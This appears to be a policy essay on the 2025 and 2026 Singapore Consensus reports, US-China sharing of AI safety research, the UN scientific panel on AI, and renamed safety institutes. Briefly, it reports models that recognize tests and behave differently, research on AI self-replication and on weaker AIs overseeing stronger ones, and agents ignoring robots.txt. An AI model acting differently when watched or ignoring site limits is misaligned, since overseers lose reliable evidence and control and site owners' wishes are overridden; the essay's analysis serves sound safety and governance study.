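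The second meeting, on May 18–19, 2026, brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries and worked in much the same way. The report on its results (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14 that includes all eight of the 2025 planners. Three of the six new members come from Chinese organizations, one from IMDA, and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. One of the report's three lead writers works for Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing. Chinese organizations therefore had a larger part in choosing the subjects and writing the text than in 2025, when two of the eight planners came from Tsinghua University.

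The Singapore Consensus is a consensus only in a loose sense. Neither edition describes a vote, and nobody signed for a company or a government. The writers looked for points that most participants could accept, so the listed contributors don't necessarily endorse every sentence. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on the priorities but disagreement about how to rank them. They also note that the contributors wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world.

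The participants agreed more about what to study than about how dangerous AI is. In 2025 they listed loss of control as a research subject while noting that some experts thought it implausible within several years and others thought it likely. People with such different forecasts can still agree to measure whether a model resists being shut down. Consensus is easier to reach on research topics, but a minister can learn little from it about how worried to be. The list is also unranked, which limits its use to a funder with a fixed budget, and neither edition assigns problems to particular laboratories or estimates their cost.

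### Four areas of research

The 2025 edition has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, on societal resilience.

Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. One obstacle is that some models can now recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't treat its test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as reliable evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in one. Researchers need tests that a model can't distinguish from real use, and the United States and China would need them too if they ever wanted to rely on each other's results.

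Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are especially difficult to keep safe. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Developers can try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Filtering the training data seems to work better. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as fixes made after training did. Researchers don't yet know which other dangerous capabilities they could limit this way.

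Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. People can't check everything a very capable model does, so researchers are studying whether weaker, trusted AI systems could supervise a stronger one. Song and colleagues point to a group at MIT that wants to calculate how reliable several layers of such supervision would be. The problem was more pressing by 2026, because developers were increasingly using AI to oversee AI inside their own companies without verifying that the overseers were trustworthy.

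Societal resilience means preparing for harms that prevention fails to stop. The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered it in one paragraph at the end of the part on control, but the 2026 edition gave it its own part because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. One problem is tracing an AI agent's online actions to the agent and to whoever is responsible for it. Several groups are developing digital credentials for agents. But some popular agents already ignore robots.txt, a file which lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should avoid, so some may ignore a new standard too.

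The contributors also sounded more alarmed in 2026. Bengio and colleagues warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years". They report that new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Participants from rival countries could evidently agree on blunt language about shared dangers, at least as individuals.

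### Where research comes close to governance

Song and colleagues limit the 2025 edition to technical safety research, "excluding AI policy research". The 2026 edition has the same limit: "AI policy research is out of scope for this report." Neither edition has a section on military AI, export controls or penalties for developers who ignore safety methods. But several of the research problems lead directly to decisions that governments would have to make.

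Red lines are one example. The 2025 edition proposed research on technical red lines, and in 2026 the contributors asked for "operationalizable" ones, precise enough to test whether a model has crossed them. They want such lines for loss of control and for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and progress becomes too fast for society to manage, but they don't draw any. Scientists could propose, for instance, that a model crosses a line when it copies itself to another computer without human help. The Consensus doesn't say who would then decide whether its developer must stop work.

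Similarly, both editions describe shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest and compare it to rival aircraft makers pooling accident data. But they don't specify who must report, how quickly or to whom.

The proposals for hardware come closest to arms control. Chips could contain mechanisms that produce trustworthy evidence of who is running what, where and how much, ideally without exposing the model. The 2026 edition suggests that companies "or even state actors" could use this evidence to prove they are keeping their commitments, which is verification in the diplomatic sense. The 2025 edition also discussed hardware that could block or halt unauthorized computing jobs, but the corresponding passage in 2026 deals only with evidence. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the change, but a government would probably accept a chip that reports on its computers more readily than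 one that can stop them.

Both editions also call for research on tracking AI hardware, "both legal and illegal". That presumably includes chips smuggled past American export controls, a subject that Chinese and American participants would find hard to discuss as purely scientific.

A note near the start of the 2026 edition sorts the priorities into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control, for funders, standards bodies and diplomats. In some of these areas, unsolved science is a minor obstacle. On child safety, for instance, Bengio and colleagues describe the research as comparatively mature and say the main gaps are common standards and their adoption.

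The 2026 Singapore Consensus concludes more broadly that "technical solutions alone will be far from sufficient." The 2025 edition had said more mildly that they were necessary but not sufficient. The 2026 edition does not claim that a lack of scientific progress is the main bottleneck, and it attributes some recent incidents to weak incentives. It also asks policymakers to set up better reporting by developers, because researchers need the data. A technical agenda therefore depends on governance for some of its evidence, as well as for the use of its results.

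Despite the scope statement, the 2026 edition includes some political advice. It rejects the idea of AI as a race between global powers and urges their leaders to agree on information sharing and joint research.

### The companion report on AI agents

The 2026 edition comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It contains ten principles, arranged by stage:

- Design and development: give an agent only the access its current task needs, make its actions traceable to an identity, and keep records that others can audit.
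- Testing and deployment: evaluate the agent before release, test it against attackers, and study how groups of agents behave together.
- Operation and monitoring: check that the agent stays within its authorized behavior, make sure people can stop it, make its reasoning understandable, and have people decide at important points.

For each principle, Bengio and colleagues looked for agreement among existing government documents and company practices. Agreement was clearest on limiting access. Two Singaporean agencies, China's industry ministry and a Chinese industry alliance all recommend it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has suggested grading how far to trust an agent's tools. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business have described ways to implement it. Bengio and colleagues note that none of this is enforceable regulation yet. But the comparison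 shows that scientists can examine rival governments' guidance without asking those governments to negotiate.

The companion report also recommends that agent developers limit permissions to the current task, that businesses deploying agents require fresh approval for anything beyond it, and that cloud providers supply isolated environments for agents to run in. These recommendations are a form of governance, but they are only advice, since nobody checks whether companies follow them.

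Human oversight was harder to define. If an agent asks for permission too often, people start approving requests without reading them. The Singapore Consensus suggests saving human decisions for risky or irreversible actions and giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable, which leaves companies to decide how much proof is enough.

The most important gap for catastrophic risk, which the text acknowledges, is agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The recommended measures are for agents that malfunction or that someone has hijacked or misused. The main report treats the danger of unintended goals as a research problem, so the practical advice is strongest where ordinary computer security already had answers.

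### Who took part

The list of Chinese contributors changed a lot between Song and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues. The table gives the main organizations.

| Participants | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Scale AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Chinese companies | No large company | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
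| Chinese universities and institutes | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University, Zhejiang University, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| US government bodies | New York City's technology office | Apparently none |
| Government AI bodies from elsewhere | Singapore, UK, Japan, South Korea, France, EU | Singapore, UK, Japan, South Korea, India, EU |

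The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a research institute under the industry ministry, which issues guidance on AI agents. China's government therefore had an indirect presence in 2026, while the US government seems to have had none. In 2025 the academy's only American counterpart was a city office. The meetings are track 1.5 overall, but they have been closer to track two for the American participants, since nobody from the federal government appears to have been there to report back.

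American officials still influenced the text indirectly. The companion report uses NIST documents and the answers that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others gave when the US government asked how to secure AI agents. It also draws on guidance that US security agencies wrote with several allies. A government can contribute to a shared technical document without sending anyone, but it can't then object to how the writers use its work.

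The lists are also relevant to the claim that repeated meetings build trust. About 35 people contributed to both editions, most of them academics, organizers or staff of nonprofit groups. But none of the 2025 contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft is on the 2026 list, and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes sent different people each time. Some of them may have stayed in touch, but the meetings have so far given company researchers and most foreign officials little chance to get to know each other over several years.

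### What has come of it

According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the 2025 conference was meant to help scientists and policymakers talk to each other and to "spur international research collaboration". Joint projects, new grants, shared tests or laws that cite the text would be good evidence of success. Bengio and colleagues describe much research since the first meeting, but they don't attribute any project, grant or policy to the 2025 list of priorities.

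Their section on loss of control shows why such credit is hard to assign. It cites work by Fudan University researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute on whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help. Scientists in both blocs were studying the same danger, as the Consensus recommends. But the Fudan group published its first results in 2024, and the British paper came out in the month of the first meeting, so the Consensus can't have prompted either. It may have encouraged later work. To find out, the organizers could ask funders which grants drew on the list and record how many of the resulting projects included researchers from both blocs.

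The clearest result is the second meeting, which had wider Chinese participation and produced practical advice on agents. People who value a lasting channel for its own sake would count that as progress.

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA staff on the OECD's AI website, presents the 2025 Singapore Consensus as an international milestone and argues that it gives countries a shared research roadmap and a common language, which would be useful to Southeast Asian states that want to coordinate their own work. This is plausible, since a small country could adopt an existing agenda more easily than it could write one. But IMDA helped to run the project, and its staff described benefits they expected rather than results.

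They also wrote that Southeast Asian countries need to align on governance as well as research priorities. Singapore pursues this through a regional working group that it chairs and that has produced guides for companies. It thus keeps the cross-bloc meeting it hosts mostly technical and deals with governance among its neighbors, where neither the United States nor China has to agree.

The 2026 contributors largely accept the main criticism, that a research list doesn't change developers' incentives. Some of the research could even make matters worse. Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. For example, better methods for supervising powerful AI could encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. A funder who simply worked through the list might pay for work like this.

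Supporters can reply that Huawei and OpenAI might never have contributed to the same document if it had proposed penalties. That may be true, but the two meetings give only limited support for keeping the agenda narrow. Large Chinese companies joined in the year the organizers added recommended practices to the agenda, so the addition evidently didn't keep them away. It may have attracted them, since they build agents themselves. And the narrower 2025 agenda had not brought in the US federal government.

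## Which AI safety research can rival states share?

A rival can gain something valuable even from a meeting that avoids politics, because research that makes AI systems safer often makes them more capable too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helps developers stop chatbots from giving harmful replies but also makes the chatbots better products.

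### Four ways cooperation can backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- Global capabilities: the research makes the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- Relative position: the rival gains more from the work than the country that shares it.
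- Other secrets: the work reveals sensitive information about something besides AI. Researchers who estimate how badly an AI-assisted cyberattack could damage a country's networks may have to describe those networks in detail.
- Sabotage and misuse: a partner hides a backdoor in shared software, or uses shared computers for something harmful.

They then rate four areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters. Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, including whether a state is keeping an agreement. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

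| Area | Global capabilities | Relative position | Other secrets | Sabotage and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

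Protocols are the most suitable to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification comes next because the parties can decide beforehand which facts to check. An evaluator who wants to find out what data went into a model has to explore the model, while a verifier only has to confirm or refute the claim that the developer used a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Working on verification jointly also helps because governments are more likely to trust a tool that their own experts helped design.

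These ratings differ only slightly, and they are the judgments of researchers who mostly favor cooperation. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper and sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore meeting, whose report cites the paper for the idea of an area of mutual interest. The paper doesn't compare the benefits of the four areas, and it doesn't advise against cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

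The name of a research field is also only a rough guide to the risk of sharing work in it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures depend on advanced capabilities or contribute to them. They list safety work that researchers can separate from capabilities, such as incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, and work that researchers can't, such as methods for supervising very capable systems. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists. The risk depends on the particular project, as three examples show.

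### Checking a claim about training compute

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, give this figure as the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government. To check the total directly, an outsider needs to know how many chips the developer used, how fast they are, how busy it kept them and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), would perform:

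10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little under a third of the threshold. With a reliable way to confirm such totals, governments could agree on a limit without trusting each other's figures, and companies could prove their claims to domestic regulators.

The total reveals fairly little, but the numbers used to calculate it are sensitive. The number of chips shows the size of a rival's program, and a Chinese company might not want to disclose chips it had obtained despite American export controls. How busy the chips were shows how efficiently the developer trains its models. Inspectors inside a data center might also learn about its security systems. A good method would therefore confirm the total without revealing the rest. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposed hardware that could monitor chips without depending on their design.

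Both sides benefit about equally from research on methods for verifying compliance, because neither learns how to build a better model. A state that wanted to cheat could hide a backdoor in the verification tool and use it to fake compliance, but developers could make that harder by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. The bigger problem is that the method may not work yet. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called the development of secure hardware verification "nascent" and said the hardware would probably have to withstand physical tampering.

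### Testing for biological weapons capability

A useful biological evaluation measures how much closer a model brings someone to a weapon than the internet alone would. Governments can use the results to identify which models need stronger safeguards. Almost every country benefits, because an engineered disease could spread far beyond where someone released it.

The test itself is harder to share. Designing it takes specialists who know which steps defeat amateurs, so a good set of questions is also a guide to the difficult parts of making a weapon. Developers can also improve their products with the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built this technique into some reasoning models. Anyone trying to create a dangerous model could use the test to measure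 their progress. A leak would therefore help a hostile weapons program or a terrorist group more than it would help a chatbot company.

Governments can limit the damage by choosing what to share. They could agree on which threats to test for and how much help from a model is too much, while keeping the test questions secret. Early experiments with secure computing environments suggest that one party could also test another's model without disclosing the test data.

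To share safety research, rival states would first have to agree on what they are measuring. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents on AI policy, collected in April 2024. A Chinese government-linked institute was testing models for hazardous chemicals, but it classed these under "content security", with gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the test was whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A model could pass a content test by refusing to give a recipe for a hazardous chemical and still help a trained chemist fix a failed experiment. The gap has probably narrowed since. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for several severe risks and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

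Despite these difficulties, many people want official talks to begin by addressing misuse by terrorists and criminals. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

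Before the September summit, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value (*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). Weapons of mass destruction and biosecurity controls on models ranked near the top in the combined scores. Kimmel found most of the respondents through his own contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide to expert opinion, but it suggests that a common enemy can matter more to negotiators than the risk of a leak.

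Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments handle these sensitive tests themselves and that standards bodies handle ordinary product safety, such as reliability. This seems right for the details of biological tests. A meeting like Singapore's, attended by staff from competing companies, is a poor place to discuss them.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, hoping to find evidence of whether it is safe that doesn't depend only on how it behaves in tests. Such evidence would be especially useful for models that can detect when they are being tested. It would benefit developers, regulators and users in both countries.

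Bucknall and colleagues don't rate interpretability, but sharing this research clearly carries some risk to a country's relative position. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. The resulting systems were no safer, but developers with fewer resources could build them more easily. American export controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' computing power, so these companies could gain more from such a discovery than their American competitors. RAND doesn't name the cases or estimate how large the gains were.

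Blomquist and colleagues cite interpretability as an example of safety work that might enable riskier applications, but later include interpretability tools among the work that researchers could credibly separate from capabilities. Both can be true because the field includes tools for auditing a finished model as well as discoveries about why models work, and the discoveries are more likely to help someone design the next model.

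The risk of exposing other secrets depends mostly on which model the researchers study. They can examine an open-weight model together without either side revealing anything private. To study the inside of a closed model, they would need its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and few companies would give those to a rival. Researchers also publish much of their work, so a talk about published results adds little to what a competitor can already read. Sharing unpublished results about the newest systems is riskier.

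### The case against sharing

Existing security rules manage these risks imprecisely. Bucknall and colleagues describe how academics check foreign partners against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the US government's list of export-controlled items. Few of these checks cover how a particular kind of AI research could help a rival, so an official might block a harmless project because of a partner's employer and miss a risky conversation between two approved scientists.

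Some objections to sharing are more basic. President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA. One reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The possible value of a short lead is a good reason to protect unpublished methods, but a weak reason to keep scientists from discussing published work.

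Another objection is that sharing safety research could increase risk even when nothing secret leaks. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. If China's AI became more reliable, its armed forces might use it more widely, including in places where a failure could start a crisis. Partly because of a similar worry, American officials refused to give Pakistan permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

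Supporters of sharing can point to the same devices. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. American officials judged that a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. That reasoning holds for AI only if American officials fear a Chinese accident more than they fear China's success. China's ambassador in Washington has argued for cooperation, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off", as AI Safety in China reported.

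Critics also doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls a 2015 agreement against government-backed theft of trade secrets that soon failed, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The two governments may also mean different things by "secure" or "controllable" AI. Kimmel would leave some disputes to other channels, and Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not part of the proposed AI talks. Kimmel also suggests that the two sides start with information they lose little by sharing and cooperate more closely later. That doesn't guarantee good faith, but each side could stop early if it got nothing back.

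Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing research through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing general methods while withholding sensitive details. They think advanced countries outside the rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", but note that the states with the most advanced AI are currently rivals. An intermediary like Singapore would have to persuade both powers that it could keep their secrets.

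### Why the safest subjects are political

The research areas that reveal the least sensitive information to rivals tend to require the most from governments. Work on protocols can include deciding how much risk is unacceptable and which incidents companies must report, and verification includes checking whether a rival is keeping its promises. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on evaluations riskier than either, although shared test methods sound much more modest. This makes sense because a rival can use a good technique right away but gains little from knowing the rules for reporting accidents.

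RAND comes to a similar conclusion while trying to protect the American lead. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It adds that the United States could learn from China on incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. An official trying to protect American technology and a campaigner for binding rules could therefore want much the same agenda.

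This is awkward for hosts who exclude governance so that everyone keeps attending, because the technical subjects that remain give security officials the best reasons to keep scientists at home or tell them to say nothing new. Participants could discuss only published work, but they would then learn less from the meeting.

Governments may object to work on a subject even if it is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that politics could make work on protocols less rigorous, and that states and companies have used standards bodies to advance their own interests. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals to declare computing power as a covert way to contain China's rise. So although verification is a promising subject for joint research, getting both governments to adopt it would be much harder.

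Scientists can do the research without waiting for that agreement. They can work out how to confirm a total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations without discussing whether anyone should limit it. Western and Chinese academics have already proposed verification research at an unofficial dialogue. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. A host could include verification research in a technical agenda without asking any government to accept an inspection. Leaving it out because it sounds political would remove one of the few subjects that rivals can study together at fairly low risk and whose results negotiators would later need.

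## Is calling AI risk technical a political choice?

Critics of technical meetings say that deciding whether verification, or any other subject, belongs on a technical agenda is a political choice, even if the resulting agenda looks scientific.

The charge of depoliticization combines three claims. Any agenda includes some harms and some experts and leaves out others. This selection benefits some countries and companies more than others. And when organizers call the result technical, they don't have to defend it, because people who would argue with a politician's decision often defer to a scientist's. Hardly anyone would deny the first claim, so the charge depends on showing that the other two are true.

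### How scientists draw the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied this kind of selection in his 1983 paper *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He used "boundary-work" to mean the way scientists describe science to set it apart from something else, usually to gain authority or protect their independence. The description changes depending on the rival. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall emphasized the usefulness of science when he compared it with religion, and its purity when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, so he could use whichever helped his case.

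Another of Gieryn's cases resembles today's dispute over AI exports. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring technology through open scientific exchange. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded by distinguishing basic science from technology, which helped protect university researchers from new controls. The distinction was reasonable, but scientists tend to stress the practical uses of basic research when they ask for money.

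In *Freedom's Laboratory* (2018), the historian Audra Wolfe describes how US officials promoted the idea during the Cold War that real science was free of politics. They did so because it made the US look better than the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party had imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity on biologists. The CIA secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which held a conference on science and freedom in Hamburg in 1953. Many participants sincerely believed in apolitical science and didn't know who was paying, but the idea still served one side. The Congress lost much of its credibility when journalists exposed the funding in the 1960s.

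The two works show that organizers can't prove an agenda is neutral by pointing to the good faith of the scientists who follow it. CERN's managers were probably sincere about neutrality too when they suppressed their staff's petitions. However, neither work shows that a technical AI meeting must serve a hidden purpose.

### Two expert bodies that would not recommend

On July 1, 2026, reporters repeatedly asked Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI, why its first report contained no policy recommendations. One asked why the panel hadn't called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence (also reported in Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). He said that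 mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Ressa said the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it didn't prescribe policy.

Their reasoning about the findings is sound. If governments could bargain over a finding on how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, nobody could rely on it. But a panel also has to choose its questions, and whether biological weapons should get more space than lost jobs depends on what people value and whom they want to protect, as well as the evidence.

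A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the clearest criticism of how the panel made such choices, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, in Tech Policy Press. They object that the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the harms and inequalities of existing systems, without explaining how it ranked them. The emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Tucker and colleagues don't doubt those members' integrity, but they say readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the importance of the risks or the makeup of the panel.

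Tucker and colleagues raise similar questions about the panel's funding and evidence. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. It warned that developers assess their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about AI capabilities. Tucker and colleagues say none of this proves that anyone has captured the panel. They disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the editors of Tech Policy Press add that the site has also received Omidyar money.

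When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for this in July. The panel wrote its report in about a month and a half, which may explain the omission.

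McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, criticizes a different bias. He says the panel assumes that poorer countries should adopt AI quickly, even though that could make them more dependent on a few foreign companies. A country might build its own data centers and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil thinks that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. Salvaggio (2026) states his complaint in the title of *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but he approves of a passage that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

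Among these critics, Tucker and colleagues want more attention to the harms of existing systems, while McNeil wants the UN to consider redistributing control over AI infrastructure. Their disagreement is a good reason for the panel to explain its choices, but it doesn't show which choices would have been right.

Even the panel's independence was a political issue. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. He says richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any such influence. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms.

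Oweke also points out that industry pays for much AI research, and that this funding favors commercial uses over studies of social effects. Because the panel's task is to summarize existing research, even an honest summary will cover less thoroughly the questions that nobody has paid scientists to study.

The panel also took two positions that many readers would call recommendations, although it had refused to make any. Ressa told reporters that the report's "strongest directional claim" was that governments should regulate the systems that spread persuasion and manipulation, rather than individual pieces of content. McNeil describes a global AI fund as the panel's proposed response to unequal access.

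The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, makes no specific recommendations either, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer article published when the second edition came out in February 2026. For that edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full control over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China and Britain backed the report. The United States, which had been named on the first edition, commented on drafts of the second but declined to support it. It's unclear whether Washington objected to the findings or was avoiding international agreements.

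Washington was clearer about its attitude to the UN panel. It forced a recorded vote on the members' appointment and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and objected to the UN trying to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel had no power to regulate, and its members later refused even to give advice, but a modest role didn't satisfy a government that objected to the panel's existence. China voiced no such objection, but it asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

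### Institutes that changed their names

Governments have also changed what AI safety covers by renaming the institutions that study it. Britain did this first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and that other government programs would deal with bias.

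People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that technology experts worried the government was turning from safety toward national security.

Whoever was right, bias is at least as technical as the subjects Kyle kept. Researchers can measure how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified women. It's much harder to measure whether a future model might escape human control, a danger that Kyle said in his letter the country could not ignore. The government was choosing subjects by priority rather than by how technical they were.

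The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to examine "adversary" AI systems for backdoors. It would also resist foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". The center's backdoor testing is technical work that openly serves one bloc.

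The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The second change may mean little because, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), an executive order required the whole executive branch to adopt the term "super intelligence".

Who directs the center matters more than its name. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according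 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Scientists from other countries can't check results they haven't seen, so a rival will trust the center's measurements less, even if they are accurate.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members had described themselves as "technical organisations" in the network's founding statement (2024). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

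Another reason may have been that "safety" had by then become a loaded word in Washington. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST had told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. A network devoted to measurement was probably easier for the Trump administration to stay in. The members have kept working on how to test advanced models, and met in Seoul to discuss best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

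If that was the purpose, technical language did help keep a reluctant United States in the network. But China is not a member, and the United States would not support a scientific report that China backed.

### What a safety agenda leaves out

An agenda limited to safety research can omit subjects that matter a great deal to one bloc or to countries outside both, most obviously military AI. Governments do discuss military AI elsewhere. About a third of the countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on it in February 2026, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). A host who says that another forum covers military AI is therefore only partly right. Adding it to a scientific meeting might not help, since the two governments could refuse there too.

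Export controls are hard to separate from safety. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It reversed the decision 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues criticize both steps as executive discretion outside any statutory process. Scientists at a technical meeting could compare what such models can do, but a narrow agenda would keep them from discussing whether one government should be able to disable the models for everyone.

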